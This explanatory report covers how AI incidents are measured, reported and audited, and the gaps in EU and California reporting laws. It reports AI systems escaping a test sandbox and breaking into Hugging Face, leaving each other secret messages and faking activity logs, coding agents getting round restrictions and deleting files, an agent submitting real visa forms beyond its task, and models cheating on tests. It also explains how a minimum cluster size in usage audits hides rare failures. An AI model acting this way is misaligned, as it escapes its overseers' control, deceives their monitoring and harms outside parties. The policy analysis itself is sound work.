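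### Which harms the news misses

News coverage favours sudden, dramatic harms that are easy to blame on AI, especially when the victims speak English and have the means to complain. It tends to miss slow or diffuse harms and harms to poor or remote communities. Other harms are hidden by confidentiality. For example, Mengesha and colleagues mention incidents related to terrorism, which governments may suppress for national security.

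*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI incidents involving children, covers 1,331 incidents: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Team members labelled each incident with the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the main failure behind it.

Sexualised images and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Emotional distress was the main harm in only 36. The researchers also had a category for desensitisation, in which children gradually stop reacting to disturbing material, but they put no incidents in it. This is weak evidence of how common desensitisation is, because there is no single event for a newspaper to report. Jiao and colleagues warn that the same applies to dependence on chatbots and to subtle persuasion. No incident in their collection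 includes a child's own account.

Jiao and colleagues attribute 779 incidents to the way people deployed or governed a system and only 196 to faults in the model itself, and conclude that testing models cannot prevent most of the harms on record. They call these findings provisional. The conclusion may be right, but a journalist can describe how a school used an AI system far more easily than diagnose a fault in its model, so incidents drawn from press reports would tend to show this pattern in any case. The people labelling failures also agreed only moderately, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions.

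A harm can also become too common to track in a database of individual incidents. Once thousands of people make sexual deepfakes of their classmates, each new case is less newsworthy. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies for harms like this.

### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for getting more out of such patchy data by estimating harm and exposure separately. The analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. "Is AI getting more dangerous?" is too vague, but "Among US users who asked a chatbot for help with suicidal thoughts in 2025, how many received a harmful reply?" is nearly precise enough.

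The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available. There are four tiers:

1. An authoritative source gives the number directly, as crash filings do for vehicles.
2. Several partial sources together allow an estimate.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

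Incident databases normally provide only a lower bound, on the reasoning that true harm cannot be less than recorded harm. The final answer is no more certain than the weaker of the two estimates.

Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends together determine the category:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
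| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain, the result is "Unclassifiable". This category is the method's best feature because it stops analysts from treating missing data as an absence of harm. Mengesha and colleagues reached this result for AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams, where attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attacks go unreported.

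The method can also give probabilities. The analyst assigns each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor; a factor of two means a 95 percent chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer draws many random values from these ranges and counts how often each category comes up. Draws in which either trend is nearly flat count as unclassifiable. The probabilities depend on uncertainty factors that the analyst chose by judgement, so they are less precise than they look.

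### Chatbots and self-harm

In their main case study, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm between US users and chatbots included a reply that encouraged or failed to discourage either. They compared 2024 with 2025.

A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching incidents. For 2024, it found two full matches, both individual suicides, and estimated the number of harms at two. For 2025, it found 12 matches and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

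Six of the 12 entries described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful replies. The other three were composite entries, which describe a pattern instead of one event, and two of these accounted for almost all of the increase. One covered a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The other covered a survey of chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote harms including suicide.

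Neither composite measures harm. OpenAI's statement gives the number of users at risk, which is closer to exposure than to harm, and the survey gives the number of chatbots. The rise from 2 to at least 10,014 therefore doesn't show how fast harm grew. It also shows that a database may not give a true lower bound on harm, because a language model may count people who received good replies.

The OECD monitor showed a similarly misleading increase. Full matches rose from 8 to 77, but removing composites and duplicates left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Individual cases tripled in both databases, but from a very small base.

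Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the totals from other sources. They put weekly US chatbot users at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, and combined these estimates with OpenAI's figures on how often users discuss suicide and how well its models respond.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
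| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The final classification is Mitigating, with medium confidence. In the simulation, which used factors of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure, Mitigating received 58.6 percent, Unclassifiable 31.6 percent and Escalating 9.8 percent. The name "Mitigating" is misleading because the estimated number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million that year.

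The incident databases had almost no effect on this result, because even 110,025 is far below 4 million. The fall from 60 to 33 percent comes from OpenAI's assessments of its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every chatbot. That is a large assumption, but the overall share would still have fallen to about 42 percent in 2025 even if other companies' chatbots had a third of the conversations and had not improved at all.

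The totals are much less certain than the share. If the estimate of users is twice the true number, the estimates of relevant and harmful conversations are also twice the true numbers, but their ratio does not change. The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, so it leaves out this shared error and probably overstates the uncertainty in harm per use.

### Incidents posted on X

News reports are a particularly poor source for technical failures that cause no physical injury, so *Scheming in the wild* looked for evidence on X. Software collected posts that combined words for AI with words suggesting covert misbehaviour, and kept only those with a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation. It then screened the posts, scored the evidence in each report out of nine and removed duplicates. Only reports that scored at least five counted.

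The study found 698 incidents in 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one for every 263 transcripts. None was catastrophic, but some caused real losses, such as when coding agents got around restrictions and deleted important files. The count also includes behaviour that is only related to scheming, such as openly disregarding an instruction, so not every incident involved an AI system secretly pursuing its own aims.

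There were 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first, while posts discussing scheming rose by a factor of only 1.7. This is decent evidence that talk about scheming does not explain the whole increase. Relative to those posts, incidents rose by a factor of about 2.9. But this comparison does not adjust for use. If people gave agents 2.9 times as many tasks in March as in October, the rate of incidents per task may not have changed.

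The researchers chose X because many of the people who post about AI there work with it or worry about its safety. Links to shared conversations are hard to fake, but screenshots are easier to alter. The method finds failures that newspapers ignore, and can do so within minutes, but its sample depends on what this group chooses to post instead of what journalists choose to cover.

### Incidents missing from corporate filings

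Companies know more about their failures than journalists do, so their disclosures might be a useful check on the databases. *Whose Risks Count?* tested this for companies that must disclose important risks to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It compared each incident with the company's filings before and after it, using 24 broad types of risk. Language models did most of the labelling, and their labels closely matched a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

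Only 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents qualified. Of the rest, 6,771 involved no company that files with the commission, and 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident.

| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 |
| Only after | 99 |
| Only before | 7 |
| Neither | 950 |

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to society such as disinformation. They reported the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases, so a count based on corporate filings would miss nearly all of them.

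The 50 percent match rate is generous because a match requires only a warning about the same type of risk, so a general sentence about AI producing inaccurate content can match hundreds of incidents. Companies must disclose what matters to investors, and a single incident, such as one bad search result from Alphabet, may not meet that standard. The lack of a matching disclosure for the other half is therefore not evidence that companies broke the law.

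The 1,901 incidents in the comparison are also a skewed sample of the 9,001. Malicious use makes up 43 percent of the 9,001 but only 8 percent of the 1,901, largely because reports of scams and deepfakes often name no company. The comparison leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

### More harm, more use or more attention

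A rising incident count could mean that AI systems fail more often, that people use them more, or that journalists and users notice more failures. *Scheming in the wild* offers some evidence for the first explanation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) supports the second. Its lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

One study compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index combines users, messages, computation and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew by a factor of 3.8 and the usage index by a factor of 19, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent.

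The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two sources. It rose sharply in the one that left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to missing company data for 2023, which is reasonable. But the decline depends on including at least one of these two public sources, and attention affects both.

In response to the concern that attention affects which incidents are recorded, Mengesha and colleagues argue that a constant bias cancels out when comparing two periods. That is correct, so the dispute is about whether the share of incidents recorded has stayed the same.

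The comparison assumes that the share of cases recorded stays constant, and the case study allows a rough test of this. Individual self-harm cases in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to six in 2025, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Recorded cases per million harmful conversations therefore rose from 0.8 to 1.5, so the share recorded seems to have nearly doubled. But if the share had stayed constant, five of the eight cases would be expected to fall in 2025, and six or more would do so 37 percent of the time by chance. The database has too few cases to confirm or reject the assumption.

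There are clearer signs that attention has changed. In the OECD monitor, entries on chatbots and self-harm, including composites and duplicates, rose almost tenfold from 2024 to 2025, while distinct individual cases rose only from one to three, which suggests that coverage grew much faster than the number of cases. On X, posts about scheming rose by 70 percent in six months. Among the companies in *Whose Risks Count?*, the share disclosing any harm from AI in their corporate filings rose from 13 percent at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026. When a company began to disclose a type of risk, it had experienced an incident of that type in the previous year only 6 percent of the time. Companies were therefore mostly responding to something other than their own recorded incidents, and journalists may well have done the same.

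Attention can also fade, and Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting now outweighs the extra publicity because routine chatbot failures no longer make the news. Consistent with this, generative-AI entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025 while business spending on the models rose 25-fold, so entries per dollar fell by 91 percent. By contrast, OpenAI's moderation actions grew almost as fast as its users' messages between 2024 and 2025 (5.1-fold and 5.8-fold). But the first comparison measures use by spending and the second by messages, and moderation actions also rise when a company gets better at finding violations.

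The share of incidents recorded has probably changed over time, and it may have risen for some harms and fallen for others. Suicides linked to chatbots became a major story in 2025, while invented facts in chatbot answers became ordinary. A small change in a count is therefore weak evidence, but a large one can still be informative. In the index by Trout and colleagues, the share recorded would have had to fall about fivefold in two years for actual incidents per unit of use to have stayed level. A fall that large is possible for trivial failures but hard to believe for deaths.

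Researchers could directly measure the share of incidents that a database captures by taking an independent list of incidents each year, such as court cases found without relying on press reports, and checking how many appear in the database. Capture–recapture methods use this overlap between lists to estimate the total number of incidents.

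## Mandatory reporting laws and the events they leave out

Press-based databases depend on someone choosing to come forward. A reporting law instead requires the company that holds the transcripts to report events that fit the law's definitions. The EU and California have such laws for the most advanced AI models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. A break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed how narrow these laws' definitions are.

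### What each law requires

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees it | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers under Article 55 that sign it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days by type; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | As for Article 55 | No |
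| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, police or another suitable authority | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
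| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier AI developers | As in California | 72 hours | State authorities | Not by the developer |

Illinois's SB 315 has the same trigger and deadline as the RAISE Act, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. Article 55 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, if they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

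The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. If an AI system only acts outside its permissions, the event meets neither definition.

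The EU has postponed only some of these duties. Those for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but it will bind almost nobody until the duties for high-risk systems take effect. In July 2026, an amending law moved those duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

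The fixed deadlines all start when a company learns of an incident, so shortening them does nothing about slow detection. A company that never looks for incidents never triggers the deadlines. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. With detection that late, even a company that met a 72-hour deadline would have left the police uninformed for about two months.

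The reports can contain very little information. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company does not have to say how much the model was used, so the state cannot calculate an incident rate. Members of the public can also file reports, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only those from developers.

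The public cannot request these reports because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The yearly summary may well show zero incidents, which could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell outside the definition, or that companies did not comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

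### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside California's law

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident, and their definitions explain why the breach did not qualify.

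| Kind of incident | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk": death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No, because the losses were far smaller |
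| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt, although OpenAI arguably lost control |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | Disputed |

The deception clause is the only one that does not require harm, but it has other conditions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists them. The model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

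When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. An outside investigation later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks very much like deception to subvert monitoring, but the findings came out in late August, after Snow had given the state's view.

SB 53's condition about evaluations excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure how well the models could hack, so Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably satisfied. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the law's wording is narrower than that.

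They consider the remaining condition, catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The breach fits part of the law's definition quite well, since it lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control. But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and one break-in with limited losses is weak evidence of such a risk.

Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, though a lawyer could argue the other side. The more serious problem is that a company has to settle these questions before it knows whether it must report, but, as Arnold and Llerena point out, incident reports are supposed to produce the information needed to answer them.

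The law's narrowness was deliberate. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed it, but has called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach.

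### Why OpenAI notified the EU

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, though it is doubtful that the wording of the AI Act alone required this. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably caused none of the four outcomes in the definition. One possible exception is serious harm to property, because Hugging Face had to contain the attack and repair its systems. Another is an infringement of fundamental rights, but only if the models took personal data.

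The case for reporting is stronger under the documents that accompany the Act. The Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report one. California has no equivalent. The Code also covers a model's entire lifecycle, including the period before release, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A breach during testing therefore counts, whatever the test was designed to elicit.

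The EU also accepts a looser link between the AI and the harm. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* (2025) describes the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, under which a provider would have to report a case where its AI system gives a wrong medical analysis and a doctor's decision based on it harms the patient. Under SB 53, a frontier model must itself "materially contribute" to a catastrophe.

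However, neither the guidelines nor the Code has the force of the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published in the legal journal *Lawfare*, argues that OpenAI's breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The legal texts suggest several ways a similar event could fall outside the reporting requirements.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development until a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol and partly on a more capable, unreleased model. If the next breach involves only an unreleased model, its developer could argue that the Act does not apply, regardless of what the Code says about the model's lifecycle.

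A company that has not signed the Code could also insist on the narrow definition. Some events, moreover, involve no break-in. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a US visa form. The practice version failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications over several months. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. This incident does not clearly meet any of the EU's four outcomes or fit any of California's categories.

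OpenAI's notification does not settle what the Act requires, because a cautious company may report more than it has to. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation's findings may clarify the definition.

The AI Office can learn about incidents that companies do not report through other channels, but the one open to ordinary users is the most limited. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Employees and contractors can report suspected violations anonymously, and companies that build products on another developer's model can complain about that developer.

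### Ten incidents and four patterns

The Hugging Face breach is a single case. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for more general reasons why reporting rules miss incidents. They drew on AI laws and on rules from health, finance and nuclear safety to write eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention. They then applied the criteria to ten incidents by hand, varying details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change. Under these criteria, five incidents needed escalation, two needed an alert, and three were discarded.

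They compared what they learned with the EU and California laws as of April 2026, and found four patterns that lead to under-detection:

| Pattern | Example | How another field handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that require confirmed harm for risks that need earlier action | A developer sees its model help someone make a weapon but cannot see what that person does next | Countries must notify the World Health Organization of any smallpox case |
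| Individual-only assessment that misses cumulative harm | Users of xAI's Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak | EU financial firms must combine IT incidents that share a root cause |
| Legally defined thresholds that nobody can test in practice | Developers have no measure of "serious harm" to health | EU financial rules use figures such as 100,000 affected clients |
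| Rules for discrete events applied to standing conditions | Psychological harm from chatbots builds up with no clear start or end | Banks escalate when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance |

Assessing incidents individually can miss very large total damage. If a model's agents attacked 60 companies in separate incidents and caused $20 million of damage at each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single incident would come near SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The EU may have a similar problem. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one failure. It cites Germany's fuel market, where sellers' pricing algorithms responded to one another and pushed prices up, although nobody had arranged this and no single system was at fault.

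The proposal for standing conditions is the most useful for measurement. A company would track how often a harm occurs and report when the rate rises well above its normal level. If a certain harm normally appears in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, the company might have to report once the rate reaches 30. Regulators would then receive a rate instead of a count that doesn't show how much the system was used. But a better classifier could also raise the recorded rate from 20 to 30, so the company would have to report changes in its monitoring too. Gomez and colleagues add that companies do not yet define such harms in the same way, and that a reliable baseline would require sustained data collection.

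The study is better evidence that these gaps exist than of how much they matter. It covers only ten chosen incidents, so it cannot show what share of all incidents the laws miss. Its results are also based on the researchers' own criteria, which are not law anywhere. Some results depend heavily on judgement. For example, the sexualised images and the psychological harm both passed a test that required "severe" harm, although neither was rated severe in any single category of harm.

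Gomez and colleagues also quote SB 53's whistleblower provisions, under which the theft of model weights can count as a critical incident if it causes property damage. The definition that governs companies' reports requires the theft to cause death or bodily injury, so the reporting gap is wider than they suggest.

### Near misses, testing and internal use

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on what data developers must keep. The paper notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government testers, breached companies and voluntary disclosures, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

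Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53. They call the law a critical first step and say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also treat sorting incoming reports as a separate design problem.

The case for including internal use is particularly strong. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers will usually be the first to use their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. A law that applies only after release would miss the period when outsiders know least about a model. After the breach, KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that decided not to disclose it.

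The case for reporting near misses is that they can reveal the same weaknesses as disasters and are far more common. Their frequency is also the main practical objection. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a rule that covered everything would bring in at least 99 other reports for each one about major harm. The ratio for AI could be much higher, since METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A small state office could not read a separate report on every attempt.

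Companies could send most of these reports in batches. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events. When a company is still dealing with an emergency, they suggest it send a short notice first and a full account later. Regulators could also let companies group similar events, so that 1,000 attempts at one kind of cheating would be a single entry with a total.

Vague triggers are harder to fix. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* points out that even the existing EU criteria remain partly unspecified, and a near miss is harder to define than an injury. If an agent tries to access a system and is blocked, one company may call it a near miss and another may call it a successful safeguard. Arnold and Llerena would base the trigger on whether an event is unexpected, shows advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking, or reveals a security failure. They accept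 that a regulator would need the power to refine such a rule over time. Until it did, companies' counts would differ mostly because they interpreted the rule differently.

Differences in monitoring would also distort the counts. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 near misses a year, but one detects 80 percent of them and the other 10 percent. The careful company files 800 reports and the careless one files 100. Ranking the companies by these counts would put the careless one ahead and give the careful one a reason to look less hard. Regulators should collect figures on exposure and monitoring alongside the reports, and not publish a ranking by count.

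Confidentiality can reduce that pressure, but it limits what others learn. A report may contain trade secrets or describe a weakness that attackers could use. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, but Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict sharing companies' assessments of internal use, which could matter for national security. GovAI wants other developers to learn from incidents. A regulator could largely meet both needs by keeping the original report secret and circulating a description of the failure without the company's name, although the largest incidents would still be easy to recognise.

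Companies' main objection is probably legal exposure. Hoefer notes that a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. All of this would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office both opened investigations. This will not have reassured its competitors, because a company that had stayed silent might have avoided both investigations.

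The usual answer is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some of the legal consequences of what it reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed one for liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI recommends trialling them. US aviation has used a version of this for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days normally avoids a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

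Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what the protection covers. If it covers only the report, a victim can still sue over the harm and use other evidence to prove it. If it also covers the event, a company could report a disaster to escape responsibility for it. Narrower protection seems better for incidents that harm outsiders, while broader protection makes sense for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate. For voluntary schemes, IAPS also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

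A safe harbour cannot help with incidents that a company fails to detect, and it does not define a near miss. But the alternative is to wait for serious harm, and by then a report may add little to what the public already knows. The most workable arrangement is probably quick reports when an AI system harms an outsider or breaks out of its developer's control, and confidential, grouped reports for the rest.

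### Which US federal measures are binding

The US has no federal law that generally requires companies to report dangerous AI behaviour. CNA, a Singapore-based broadcaster, set out the existing rules in September 2026. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data, and some federal laws cover particular industries, such as healthcare and finance. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no duty to disclose it if none of these rules applies.

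The federal government took several steps towards a reporting system in the autumn.

| Measure | What it covers | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| White House demand, October 2026 | Immediate disclosure of AI incidents and remedies for any harm | Officials call it a duty but have not specified a penalty |
| Practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, October 2026 | How to prepare for, investigate and share information about incidents in training and testing | No |
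| White House accord with six AI companies, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | No |
| Bills in Congress | Reports of dangerous behaviour; a "duty of care" to prevent harm | Only if Congress passes them |

The disclosure demand followed news of the visa applications and came from the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump had set up on 4 October. The task force called disclosure a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (2026), but did not say how it would check compliance or what would happen to companies that refused. No law backs the demand, so it is best understood as political pressure, though companies that deal with the government may find it hard to ignore.

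A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reports. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) also quotes his warning to developers whose products hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." Clayton also wants candid discussion with the companies, which conflicts with mandatory reporting unless the new process protects what they report. The task force's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027, within 120 days of its creation.

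The voluntary practices have the broadest definition. NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face breach would therefore qualify, and the visa applications probably would too. Events caused mainly by an attacker's instructions do not count.

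The agencies also define a control near miss and provide channels for companies to share both kinds of event. They recommend that companies preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and find the root cause before restarting a system. These practices are voluntary, but they would fill many of the gaps in the state laws if companies followed them.

The accord has produced firmer dates, though not for incident reports. CNA reported that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December. They agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by that January date. An auditor may find incidents that a company missed, but the White House statement on the meeting did not mention any duty to report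 them to the government.

A binding federal rule could replace California's. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter, even if companies that follow it never send a report to California.

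## Audits of samples of real AI use

Reporting laws cover only the incidents that a company knows about. The company's own logs may contain others, but a developer with millions of conversations a day cannot have people read them all, and users would object to staff reading their conversations. Developers now have AI models read a sample and show staff only summaries and totals. These usage audits can find problems that nobody reported, but they can also miss problems because of how they select and group conversations.

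### How Clio works

An influential early tool of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the process, which has five main steps:

1. **Sampling.** Clio draws conversations at random. In another version it draws Claude's replies at random and takes the conversations they belong to, so a conversation with 100 replies is about 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single reply.
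2. **Summarising.** A small model describes each user's request in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. It can also answer fixed questions, such as how concerning the conversation is on a scale of 1 to 5.
3. **Clustering.** A program turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
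4. **Minimum size.** Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. **Aggregate output.** A larger model reads some of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description. Another check removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information. Analysts see the titles, descriptions and sizes.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so cost is not much of an obstacle to large samples.

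Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on about 19,500 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94 percent to the right broad category. On a similar set of harmful conversations, accuracy fell to 84 percent. They suspect this was partly because Claude was evasive about harmful topics, both when writing the test conversations and when classifying them. People also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several subjects, where the summaries left out some of the subjects.

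In a privacy test of 5,000 conversations, about 10 percent of raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or small group, compared with 1.5 percent of summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. But if clusters averaged 100 conversations each, the test covered only about 50 descriptions, and by the rule of three up to 6 percent of descriptions could still contain private information.

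### What a minimum cluster size hides

The minimum cluster size protects people with unusual problems. If only three users discuss a rare disease in a certain village, a cluster about them could reveal who they are. But the minimum can also hide a rare and dangerous failure of the AI system, because such a failure also produces a small cluster.

Anthropic has not published the minimum number of conversations a Clio cluster must contain for analysts to see it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes an attack on Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 as an example. Suppose an audit with that minimum samples a million conversations, and a chatbot encourages a dangerous fast in 1 of every 100,000. The sample would contain about ten such conversations, too few for analysts to see as a cluster, even though there would be about 10,000 in a billion conversations.

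The behaviour has to occur in about 63 of every million conversations for the sample to have a 95 percent chance of containing at least 50 such conversations. If reviewers instead read all one million conversations and found nothing, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 3 per million on the behaviour's rate. The minimum size therefore makes the audit about 20 times less sensitive to rare behaviour, even with perfect clustering.

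Clustering is rarely perfect, so the ten conversations might end up with 990 others in a cluster about weight loss. The model that names the cluster reads 50 randomly chosen summaries, and there is a 60 percent chance that these include none of the ten. Even if it reads one of them, it is instructed to choose a name that fits most of the summaries. Analysts would see a cluster of 1,000 conversations named "Give advice on losing weight".

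The rule about accounts can also hide frequent behaviour. If one person uses a chatbot 500 times to plan a crime, those conversations may form a large cluster, but Clio discards the cluster because it comes from a single account.

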